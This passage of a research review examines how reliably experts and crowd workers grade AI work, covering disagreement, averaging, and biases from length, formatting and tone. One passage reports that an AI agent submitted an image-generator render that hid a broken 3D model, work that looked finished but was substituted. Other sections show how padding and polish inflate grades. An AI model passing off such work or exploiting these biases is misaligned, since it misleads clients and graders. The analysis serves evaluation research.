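|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of disagreement were 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when information was missing and 0.15 when there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55.

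Graders probably disagree partly because they fill in missing details differently. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study described having to picture the person who would receive each reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Medical uncertainty may cause less disagreement, because a grading criterion can be easy to apply even when the medical question is hard. Two physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that an answer acknowledged the evidence was unclear.

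This is weaker evidence than the odds ratio suggests. Borgohain and Mariathas do not report adjusting for which criteria the physicians applied to each type of conversation, although disagreement was 30% for criteria about seeking context and 19% for those about hedging. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would not resolve most disputes.

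Borderline quality also predicted disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas scored each answer by the share of physicians' verdicts in its favour. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and in 38.5% where it was below half. Part of this relationship is circular, as the researchers acknowledge. When two physicians split over a case, half of its verdicts are favourable, so disputed cases pull an answer's score towards the middle. The relationship remained when the researchers left each case out of its own score, but it then explained only 3% of the variation. The figures also reveal less about bad answers than good ones, because the group below half mixes very poor answers with nearly acceptable ones.

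GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models, which fits the same pattern. Part of that finding is arithmetic, because even graders whose skill never changes should separate deliverables least well when a model is close to professional quality. Suppose a grader's impression of each deliverable is its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If one deliverable is two points better, the grader will prefer it 92% of the time, and two such graders will agree 85% of the time. If it is only half a point better, the grader will prefer it 64% of the time, and two graders will agree 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

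When deliverables are close to professional quality, they may also be good in different ways. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was especially strong on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. When one report looks better and another is more accurate, a grader's choice depends on how much weight they give to layout. Disagreement caused by these different weightings is pattern noise. Missing context probably explains less of the disagreement in GDPval than in HealthBench, since graders described 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified.

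### Do graders recognise their own verdicts?

If a verdict reflects a settled opinion, the grader should notice when someone reverses it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific, none of whom took part as professionals judging work in their own field.

Each of Wu's 50 workers read 20 pairs of short AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After some pairs, a new page showed the chosen response by itself and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that identified it as the worker's choice. Workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness" and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, where people missed 87% of swaps.

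Some workers defended a choice they hadn't made. One had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the worker praised the other response as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. In 21% of swapped trials, the worker's reason matched the response on the screen. In another 34.5%, it matched the response the worker had originally chosen, so the workers still held part of their first judgment. Most of the other reasons were too vague to match to either response.

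The 91% overstates how often people forgot their choice. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed the website had made a mistake. Nine workers reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again, so the experiment measures whether people notice a false record of their verdict, not how often they would change it.

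Applying the figure to experts would be a mistake. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison, and a lawyer who has just rejected a memo for giving the wrong notice period would probably notice if the form recorded an approval. Professionals might do worse on close calls or long batches of similar answers, but the experiment didn't test this. It does show that people can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made, so a grader's written justification may not be the reason they had when choosing.

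### What averaging does

Adding graders reduces noise because individual errors partly cancel. Let S be the variance in scores that comes from differences graders agree on, and N the variance that comes from one grader's noise. The reliability of a single grader is then

r = S / (S + N).

If k graders make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves S unchanged but divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is

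S / (S + N/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single grader's reliability is 0.40, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.67 (1.2/1.8) for the average score of three graders and 0.86 (3.6/4.2) for nine. The returns diminish quickly. Six graders would reach 0.80, but reaching 0.90 would take 14.

Only three graders judged each GDPval deliverable, so if a single grader's reliability is about 0.40, the average of their three verdicts has a reliability of about 0.67.

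A reliable average takes many more graders when each one is less reliable. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated answers to patients' questions. Reliability was 0.109 for one clinician and 0.379 for the average of all five. By the same formula, the average would need 33 clinicians to reach a reliability of 0.80. Yet the clinicians' overall preferences were fairly clear. They ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first 63% of the time and Google Search last 57% of the time. As with GDPval's win rates, averaging over many questions can make up for unreliable individual grades.

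Published figures may overstate the reliability of averaged ratings. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Reliability on four scales was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single rater and 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings. The higher figures correspond to about 15 raters, but each transcript had only eight to ten. With nine raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.69 to 0.76. The paper warns that its averaged figures are descriptive summaries.

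On a fifth scale, single-rater reliability was 0.03, and averaging the ratings raised it only to 0.30. The simulated clients offered little resistance, so the experts had few chances to see the skill that the scale was meant to measure, and S in the formula was close to zero. Low reliability can therefore result from work that barely differs rather than from poor graders.

Whether to add more graders or more tasks depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to send one memo needs more graders for that memo. Someone estimating a system's average score usually gains more from new tasks, because each one helps average out differences between tasks as well as noise. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more responses per item, combined with measures that account for how the ratings are distributed. Its data included ratings of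 toxic language and chatbot safety, so its advice may not apply to experts grading long reports.

Training a reward model also averages over many verdicts. Wu trained small reward models on about 160,000 human preferences after reversing some at random. With 10% reversed, the accuracy of one model fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in score did much more damage and nearly eliminated the difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses. Real graders also err most on close pairs, but this test is harsher than random error because Wu reversed every selected pair, while graders who can't tell two responses apart get about half of such pairs wrong.

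### When graders apply different standards

Jafari and colleagues don't regard much of the disagreement among their psychiatrists as noise, because the word implies that graders ought to agree. Across all their scales, reliability was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.52 for the average of three. Single-rater reliability was lowest, at 0.09, for whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on this scale because they didn't state outright that the writer was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

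Krippendorff's alpha for this scale was −0.20. A constant gap between graders counts as disagreement in alpha, and a large enough gap makes it negative even if no graders rank the replies in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but a psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 barely distinguishes between them.

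If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2 because their standards differ, the average of 3 represents neither standard, as Jafari and colleagues object. This may do little harm when ranking AI systems, because subtracting two points from every reply doesn't change their order. But the gap decides whether a reply is judged safe enough to send, and adding psychiatrists would only give a more precise estimate of the profession's average standard. Somebody has to set the standard by deciding whether the AI must identify itself. Graders can then check whether each reply does so, and they should rarely disagree.

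Jafari and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the disagreement isn't measurement error. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. Only one psychiatrist represented each clinical outlook, so the study also can't separate the outlook from the person. Still, the interviews show that at least some of the disagreement was deliberate. Scores also differed more on replies about suicidal thoughts than on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

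### A bias that every grader shares

The Spearman–Brown formula describes how closely one panel's average would match the average of another panel like it, but not how close either would come to the truth. Suppose every lawyer overrates tidy memos by one point on a ten-point scale, and each lawyer's individual errors have a standard deviation of two points. The typical error of the average grade from k lawyers is then √(1² + 2²/k) points.

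| Number of graders | Reliability, starting from 0.40 | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

With a hundred lawyers, the panel's grade is almost perfectly reliable but still has the one-point bias. The grade is also more convincing, because a second panel of a hundred would give the same one.

Majority voting can even lead to more wrong memos being accepted. Suppose each lawyer accepts 40% of wrong memos, as in the earlier invented example. If every wrong memo is equally hard to spot and the lawyers work independently, a majority of nine will accept only 27% of them. But errors differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each lawyer misses them 10% of the time, while the other half are buried in amendments, and each lawyer misses them 70% of the time. A single lawyer still accepts 40% of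 wrong memos on average, but a majority of nine accepts about 45%, because it catches almost all of the easy errors and misses 90% of the hard ones.

Discussion among graders can create shared errors too. Wahid and colleagues warn that when cancer doctors review cases together, social influence may spread a mistake through the group, and they suggest that each doctor write down a recommendation before the discussion. Jafari and colleagues worry that long training sessions would make graders conform to one another. Graders would agree more in both situations, but their errors would no longer be independent, so averaging would remove less error than the formula predicts.

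## Do length, formatting and a confident tone sway expert graders?

Experiments can reveal a bias that all graders share, which agreement figures can't. Researchers change a feature that shouldn't affect the grade, show each version to a different group of graders, and compare the scores. Length, formatting and tone are worth testing this way because an AI system can change all three without making its work more correct. Few of these experiments have involved professionals. Most studies are correlational, and although they found that graders preferred longer or better laid-out work, that work may also have been better.

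### Formatting

GDPval's graders explained their rankings in writing, and Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these explanations to find out why AI models lost to human professionals. The most common reason Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions. GPT-5 had the fewest of these failures and lost mainly because of formatting. It did better than Claude on plain text but worse on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides.

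Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to view its files as images and check the layout, avoid unusual characters, check its work for correctness, and cut excess words. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The gain can't be attributed to layout alone, since the same prompt also asked for correct and concise work.

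Graders can reasonably care about layout, since a slide deck with text running off the page is unfit for a client meeting. Layout biases them when it affects their other judgments, as when attractive slides make a faulty forecast look sound. GDPval's overall preferences can't show whether this happened. The graders' written explanations help only a little, because the researchers gave each one a single label and because people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, as *Aligning to Illusions* showed with crowd workers.

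Style can also affect a grade by revealing who did the work, as it may have done in GDPval. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated replies to patients' questions as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. Chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician received the highest ratings. These participants were not clinicians, and empathy may depend on the supposed author more than a spreadsheet's accuracy does. But a grader who recognises an AI system's style could mark its work up or down for that reason alone.

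### What padding does to a grade

The clearest experiment on experts comes from peer review, where the graders judged human work. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took ten reviews of papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and padded a copy of each by repeating headings as introductory sentences, copying the summary into other sections, and pasting in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755 without any new criticism. They then randomly assigned 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, to rate one version or the other. These evaluators had expertise close to the paper's topic and could read the paper, but hadn't previously seen the original review.

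On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. That 0.56-point difference is large compared with the normal variation between reviews. In the wider study, the quality evaluators agreed on had a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so padding raised the average score by nearly three quarters of a standard deviation. Ratings of coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the padded versions covered nothing new.

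Averaging ratings from about 23 people for each version of each review did not remove the bias. Padding raised reviewers' ratings by 0.58 points and those of the more senior meta-reviewers by 0.39, but there were too few meta-reviewers to establish that they were less affected.

This doesn't prove that a lawyer would be swayed by a padded memo. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study and faced no consequences for a careless rating. They may also have taken length as a sign of diligence, which is reasonable with a human reviewer, who has to spend time writing each extra paragraph. An AI system can produce extra paragraphs in almost no time, so experts who judge its work the same way would be misled more often.

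### Longer answers may also cover more

Studies of clinicians grading chatbots seldom separate the effect of length from that of content. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023), licensed health professionals judged replies to 195 questions from Reddit and preferred ChatGPT's reply to the physician's in 79% of evaluations. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52. A physician can answer a question in that space, but a longer reply also has room to explain the cause, list warning signs and express sympathy.

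Later comparisons have similar results and often the same problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, 61% of the 188 participants were health care workers. Between 87% and 97% of participants preferred ChatGPT's replies to patients' complaints over the staff's. ChatGPT's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's averaged 76. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, three clinicians who didn't know the source of the answers gave the AI system's an average of 4.37 out of 5 and other clinicians' 3.58. Average scores like these don't separate the graders' opinion of the content from their opinion of its presentation.

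Extra words seem to matter most when an answer is short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and AI replies averaged 1,471. Raters were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when they were longer, but length had no significant relation to satisfaction with the AI replies. *DiaGuide-LLM* also found no correlation between the length of GPT-4o's answers about diabetes and the ratings those answers received for knowledge.

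Length was far more strongly associated with accuracy ratings in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, a study of answers about hip replacement. Each doubling of an answer's word count multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 16, or by about 10 after adjustment for which AI system wrote it. The answers were short, though. GPT-4's averaged 62 words and GPT-4o's 78, yet the two systems received similar accuracy ratings.

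Ordinary users show the same pattern in a larger dataset. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and choose the better answer. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers, but by only 6% among longer ones.

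Diminishing returns to length make more sense if the early words supply what the reader needs. If graders rewarded length regardless of content, the thousandth word would raise a score about as much as the hundredth. Diminishing returns don't rule out bias, however, because a short answer can also make a poor first impression that has little to do with what it leaves out.

Clinicians' own reasons suggest that they value the additional content in longer answers. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians asked their own medical questions and compared answers from two unnamed AI models, giving 1,571 preferences. The median preferred answer was 4,386 characters long and the median rejected one 3,804, a difference of about 15%. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. But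 a grader impressed by length would also write "more detailed", so the reasons don't establish whether the clinicians were responding to content or to length.

The problem with length is easier to see with a rubric, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Two studies from 2026 examined this with AI graders, so they are evidence about rubric scoring but can't show how human experts respond to length.

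In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models answer 406 clinical cases, with instructions to be concise, answer normally, or give detail. One model's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and the other's from about 800 to 2,500. An automated grader scored the answers against criteria written by physicians. For every extra 1,000 characters, the answers earned about 6% more of the available points. Asking for detail changed the content as well as the length, so some of those points were presumably for additional, relevant medical information.

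Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had AI models answer 24 exam questions and AI graders score them. Within a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the grader. But one model wrote about 520 characters per answer and the other about 230, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Lin concludes that the graders rewarded meeting more criteria, which usually took more words, rather than length itself.

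That explanation is plausible, but the comparison between models is weaker evidence than it looks. It involved two model families, one verbose and one terse. If the verbose family's answers were slightly worse, graders who favored length could still have scored the two families equally.

### What style control can and can't separate

Researchers often try to use statistics to remove the influence of length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, to Chatbot Arena, a website where ordinary users compare answers from unnamed AI models. Style control adapted an approach from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which corrected for length in the preferences of AI graders.

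Style control takes the Bradley–Terry formula, with r now standing for an AI system's overall strength, and adds a term for the difference in style:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γd)).

For length, d is usually

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

rescaled so that a one-standard-deviation difference counts as 1. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The method estimates γ and all the systems' scores together from the votes. Headings, lists and bold text can each have a term of their own.

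Suppose two equally strong systems draft the bakery's memos, and Memo A's length advantage is two standard deviations. If γ is 0.25, the length term adds 0.5 to the exponent, and Memo A should win 62% of the time. Setting d to zero removes the length term and returns the prediction to 50%. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjusted ranking as answering the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

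Controlling for style can matter when systems are close. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model, and visitors to a language-modelling conference and an accompanying website voted on the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. A model trained by NVIDIA led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 rating points to 1,161, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between the two. After style control, they were almost level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

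Researchers voting on answers about scientific literature seemed less influenced by length. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 20,832 such votes. They first told the AI models to write plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent, so that lists and bold text couldn't affect the result.

The table shows the chance that an answer beats an otherwise equal rival when it has one standard deviation more of a feature, calculated from each published coefficient. A value of 50% means the feature gives no advantage, and "unclear" means the estimate's 95% interval includes 50%.

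| Study | Voters | Longer | More bold text | More lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Ordinary users | 56% | 50% | 51% |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Ordinary users | 52% | 53% | 50% (unclear) |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | Conference and online visitors | 54% (unclear) | 56% | 57% |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | Online visitors | 60% | 50% (unclear) | 56% |
| Wu and colleagues | Clinicians | 53% (unclear) | 65% | 40% |
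| Zhao and colleagues | Researchers | 54% | removed | removed |

The comparison is rough because the studies adjusted for different sets of features and Zilinskas and colleagues scaled the differences in another way. Still, neither group of professionals appears immune to style. The clinicians' preference for bold text is the largest effect in the table.

The estimates for individual features are unstable, though. In Huang and colleagues' study, bold text helped in the first round but not in the second. Longer answers tend to contain more headings, lists and bold text, which makes the effect of each feature hard to separate. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they tested it alone, 19% when they included other formatting, and 11% when they also added length and measures of language. It would therefore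 be rash to conclude that clinicians like bold text and dislike lists.

The effect on rankings also varies. Among MedArena's clinicians, ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third. In the French data, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

Style control can change a ranking without making it more accurate. If an answer wins because it covers the notice period, the address and the rent, that coverage also makes it longer, and style control can attribute part of the win to length and subtract it. Accounting for each system's overall strength doesn't solve this, since the same system may write more on some questions because it knows more about them.

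Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment helps by comparing their rankings with seven capability benchmarks. If formatting were mainly a source of bias, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks. Instead, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did. On the broadest benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after adjusting for all features. The differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted correlations were too uncertain to show that the adjustment reduced agreement, but there was no sign that it helped.

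Benchmarks are an imperfect check on whether presentation biases graders, because their scores don't reflect how easy an answer is to read. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed can separate bias from quality. For example, researchers could give half of a group of lawyers a memo in plain paragraphs and the other half the same sentences with headings and bold text. If the lawyers who saw the formatted version thought the legal analysis was more accurate, the formatting would have biased them.

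### Tone

The best evidence about confident writing comes from crowd workers. Hosking and colleagues used language models to write answers that were more or less assertive, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Assertiveness skewed the workers' perception of factual errors, and they reported fewer in the more assertive answers. Because the researchers varied assertiveness deliberately, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the workers were not experts in the subjects of the answers and may have had little besides tone to judge by.

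Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI system's answers, even when the answers are no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), in which people read explanations of different lengths and judged how likely the answers were to be correct. Again, the participants were not professionals grading work in their own field.

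A study by Kabir and colleagues (2023) came closer to expert grading. They compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers on Stack Overflow. About half of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information, but the twelve programmers in a user study still preferred ChatGPT's answer in more than a third of cases, citing its thoroughness and articulate language. The researchers did not vary tone separately from the rest of the answer, and twelve programmers are too few for a precise estimate.

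A warm tone, like a confident one, may influence graders. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports that chatbot replies to patients contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and less directive language than physicians' replies. The online participants rated the chatbot replies higher on empathy, quality and trust. The researchers did not test each kind of wording separately, and the chatbot replies also contained more medical information.

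In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and the emotional tone of answers on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They acknowledge on the site that answers with a more positive tone may also be better, so this method has the same weakness as controlling for length.

Tone is also partly a matter of substance. If the amendment to the bakery's lease clearly requires six months' notice, a memo that says so firmly is better than one that calls the period uncertain, but if the amendment is ambiguous, the firm memo is worse. A lawyer who rewards confidence in the first case and penalises it in the second is judging well. A lawyer who treats confidence as evidence that the writer has checked the lease is making an error. To detect this error, researchers would have to give professionals correct and incorrect versions of the same work, each in a firm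 and a hesitant tone. If tone only changed how pleasant the work was to read, professionals would accept the incorrect version equally often in either tone.

How a confident tone affects professionals is largely unknown. It should matter less to them than to crowd workers, because they can check claims that crowd workers can't. That advantage shrinks when checking is slow, since a lawyer who doesn't open the amendment knows little more about the notice period than anyone else.

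### Does expertise protect graders?

Experts and ordinary users seem to differ most on details that take knowledge to assess, such as whether a citation supports a claim. In *SciArena*, Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to sort the citations in each answer into those that supported its claims and those that were irrelevant or contradicted them. The researchers judging the answers tended to prefer those with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.155) and to reject those with more irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154). On Search Arena, a similar site for ordinary users, people seemed to reward both supporting citations (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27).

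The number of citations also swayed the researchers less than it swayed Search Arena voters, with a coefficient of 0.039 compared with 0.209. Expertise probably explains part of the difference, but the researchers also had an hour of training, and the two sites attracted different questions.

*OmniScientist* (2025) also reports that the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes for AI-written literature reviews when one answer had many more than the other. It attributes this to a visual bias. In its example, though, the losing review had only five citations, which is too few for a literature review. Whether a long reference list is a surface feature or part of the required work depends on the task.

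Experts may also be better at judging different qualities separately. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) discusses ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers gave almost interchangeable scores on the four criteria, as though each were rating a single general impression, whereas the experts' scores differed from one criterion to another.

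When graders score from a single general impression, fluent writing can raise the score for factual accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha for the crowd workers' fluency ratings was −0.39, though a constant difference in strictness could explain the negative value. The experts' advantage may also have come from knowing how to evaluate summaries, which is different from knowing the subject of the news story.

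Wu and Aji ran a more direct test in *Style Over Substance* (2025), giving crowd workers, expert annotators and AI graders machine-written answers with different kinds of deliberate flaws. Overall, the graders rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments on several dimensions instead of one overall preference. This improved the AI graders' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those of the crowd workers, who may not have been able to tell whether an answer was accurate.

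Expertise does not remove every bias, since padding raised the scores that experienced conference reviewers gave. There is also no good evidence on how much expertise reduces the effect of polish on judgments of AI work. The clinicians' and researchers' votes show only correlations, the padding trial used human writing, and the experiments on tone tested people outside their professions.

How attentively judges read may matter as much as their credentials. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. The advantage of a varied vocabulary, which users can notice only by reading, barely changed. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have differed in other ways.

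Professionals also vary in how much time they spend on a verdict. MedArena's clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to choose between two answers, while GDPval's graders spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. Bold text that sways a clinician in a one-minute vote may not sway the same clinician during an hour-long review of a treatment plan.

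## Do experts catch the errors in work that looks finished?

Experts' grades can't show which errors the experts missed, so researchers need a more reliable check to compare the grades with. They can plant errors in the work, inspect the source files behind a deliverable, carry out a proposal to see whether it works, or have a computer check a proof step by step.

These checks can also help explain why a grader accepted faulty work. In the bakery's case, a lawyer might approve the memo with the wrong notice period without opening the amendment. A lawyer who does open it might find an unsigned copy and be unable to tell whether it took effect. Or the memo might state that its author has reviewed every amendment, and the lawyer might believe it. More time would help a lawyer who hasn't opened the amendment. It wouldn't help one who lacks the signed copy, and one who trusts the memo would see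 no reason to use the extra time.

### Errors planted on purpose

Medical journals were testing reviewers with planted errors well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major errors planted in its methods (*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?*, 2008). Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, although many had received training in between.

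Pooling reviewers' lists of errors has an advantage over majority voting, since only one reviewer has to raise a problem. Three reviewers who each found 29% of the errors would find 64% between them (1 − 0.71³) if they worked independently and all errors were equally easy to find. But some errors were easier to find than others. Reviewers most often reported a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, so the averages could understate what they noticed.

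Those reviewers were reading human work, without seeing a machine's opinion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a diagnostic category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

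Every radiologist had the image on the screen, so failing to open a file can't explain these results. The suggestion seems to have persuaded many of them, and experience protected them only partly. The very experienced group was small, so its figures are imprecise. It is unclear how well the result applies to written work. A memo gives reasons for its conclusion, which might make it more persuasive but might also give an expert more to check.

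### The bathroom in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs. Each project includes the client's brief and input files, and a deliverable by a paid professional. Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

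These evaluators judge as a client would, so they aren't necessarily experts in each project's field. But like expert graders, they have to decide whether complicated work that looks finished really is.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports a best automation rate of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the RLI came out less than a year earlier. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A separate AI critic inspected each deliverable and sent it back for revision until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The critic therefore had a chance to catch the obvious faults before the human evaluators saw the work.

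A client who wanted to redesign a bathroom supplied a scanned plan of the property, site photos and measurements, and asked for a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic renders. To make such a render, a designer normally builds a 3D model to the measurements, adds materials and lighting, and has software compute a picture from it, so the picture matches the model. If the client wants the basin moved, the designer moves it in the model and renders the room again.

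OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive render, but made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model had no textures and malformed basic shapes. The render was therefore no evidence that the 3D model was good, and the client couldn't have used the two together to develop the design.

Studying the picture more closely might not have exposed the substitution. In a December 2026 study that appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emberson and Das found that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to guessing. An architect would probably do better with a bathroom, for instance by noticing a window in the wrong place. But a picture could match every site photo and still be AI-generated.

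Almost anyone who opens the model file, however, can see the problem. Finding it mostly requires knowing how to use the software and being in the habit of checking. A grader who approved this bathroom from the picture would have missed the problem because they didn't check the file, and a second grader working from the same picture would probably do no better.

Other faults are visible in the picture but take a trained eye to notice. Another RLI client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of a rectangular one. A marquise cut is long and pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier AI systems, but on closer examination the Center for AI Safety judged it unprofessional because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. A jeweller would probably notice this sooner than the buyer would.

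### An AI grader that accepted too much

Opening every file takes time, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned the judge by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about 3% of the deliverables from four older models, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then ran it on two newer models that they hadn't used for tuning.

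The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and the 240 projects.

| | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the judge | Fewest wrong approvals by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 28 of 225 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 25 of 220 |

The last column treats the human verdicts as correct. The judge accepted 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables and the humans accepted only 15, so the judge wrongly approved at least 28. Its false approval rate was therefore at least 12% for GPT-5.5, and it was at least 11% for Opus 4.8. Because the humans rejected nearly all the work, even these low rates mean that most of the judge's approvals were wrong. The human evaluators had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge accepted, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 ones.

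The tuning could not have ruled this out. A judge that accepts eight projects out of 240 has the same acceptance rate as evaluators who accept eight different ones. On the older models' work, the judge's wrong approvals and wrong rejections may have been equal in number. If newer models produce more work that is faulty but looks finished, wrong approvals will increase and outnumber wrong rejections.

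The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging an RLI deliverable requires using professional software well, which is among the weakest skills of current agents. A judge that can't reliably operate the 3D program won't catch the bathroom fake. Human graders who don't know the program, or don't have it installed, have much the same problem.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can be useful for tracking which models are improving, even if it badly misjudges how much of their work a client would accept.

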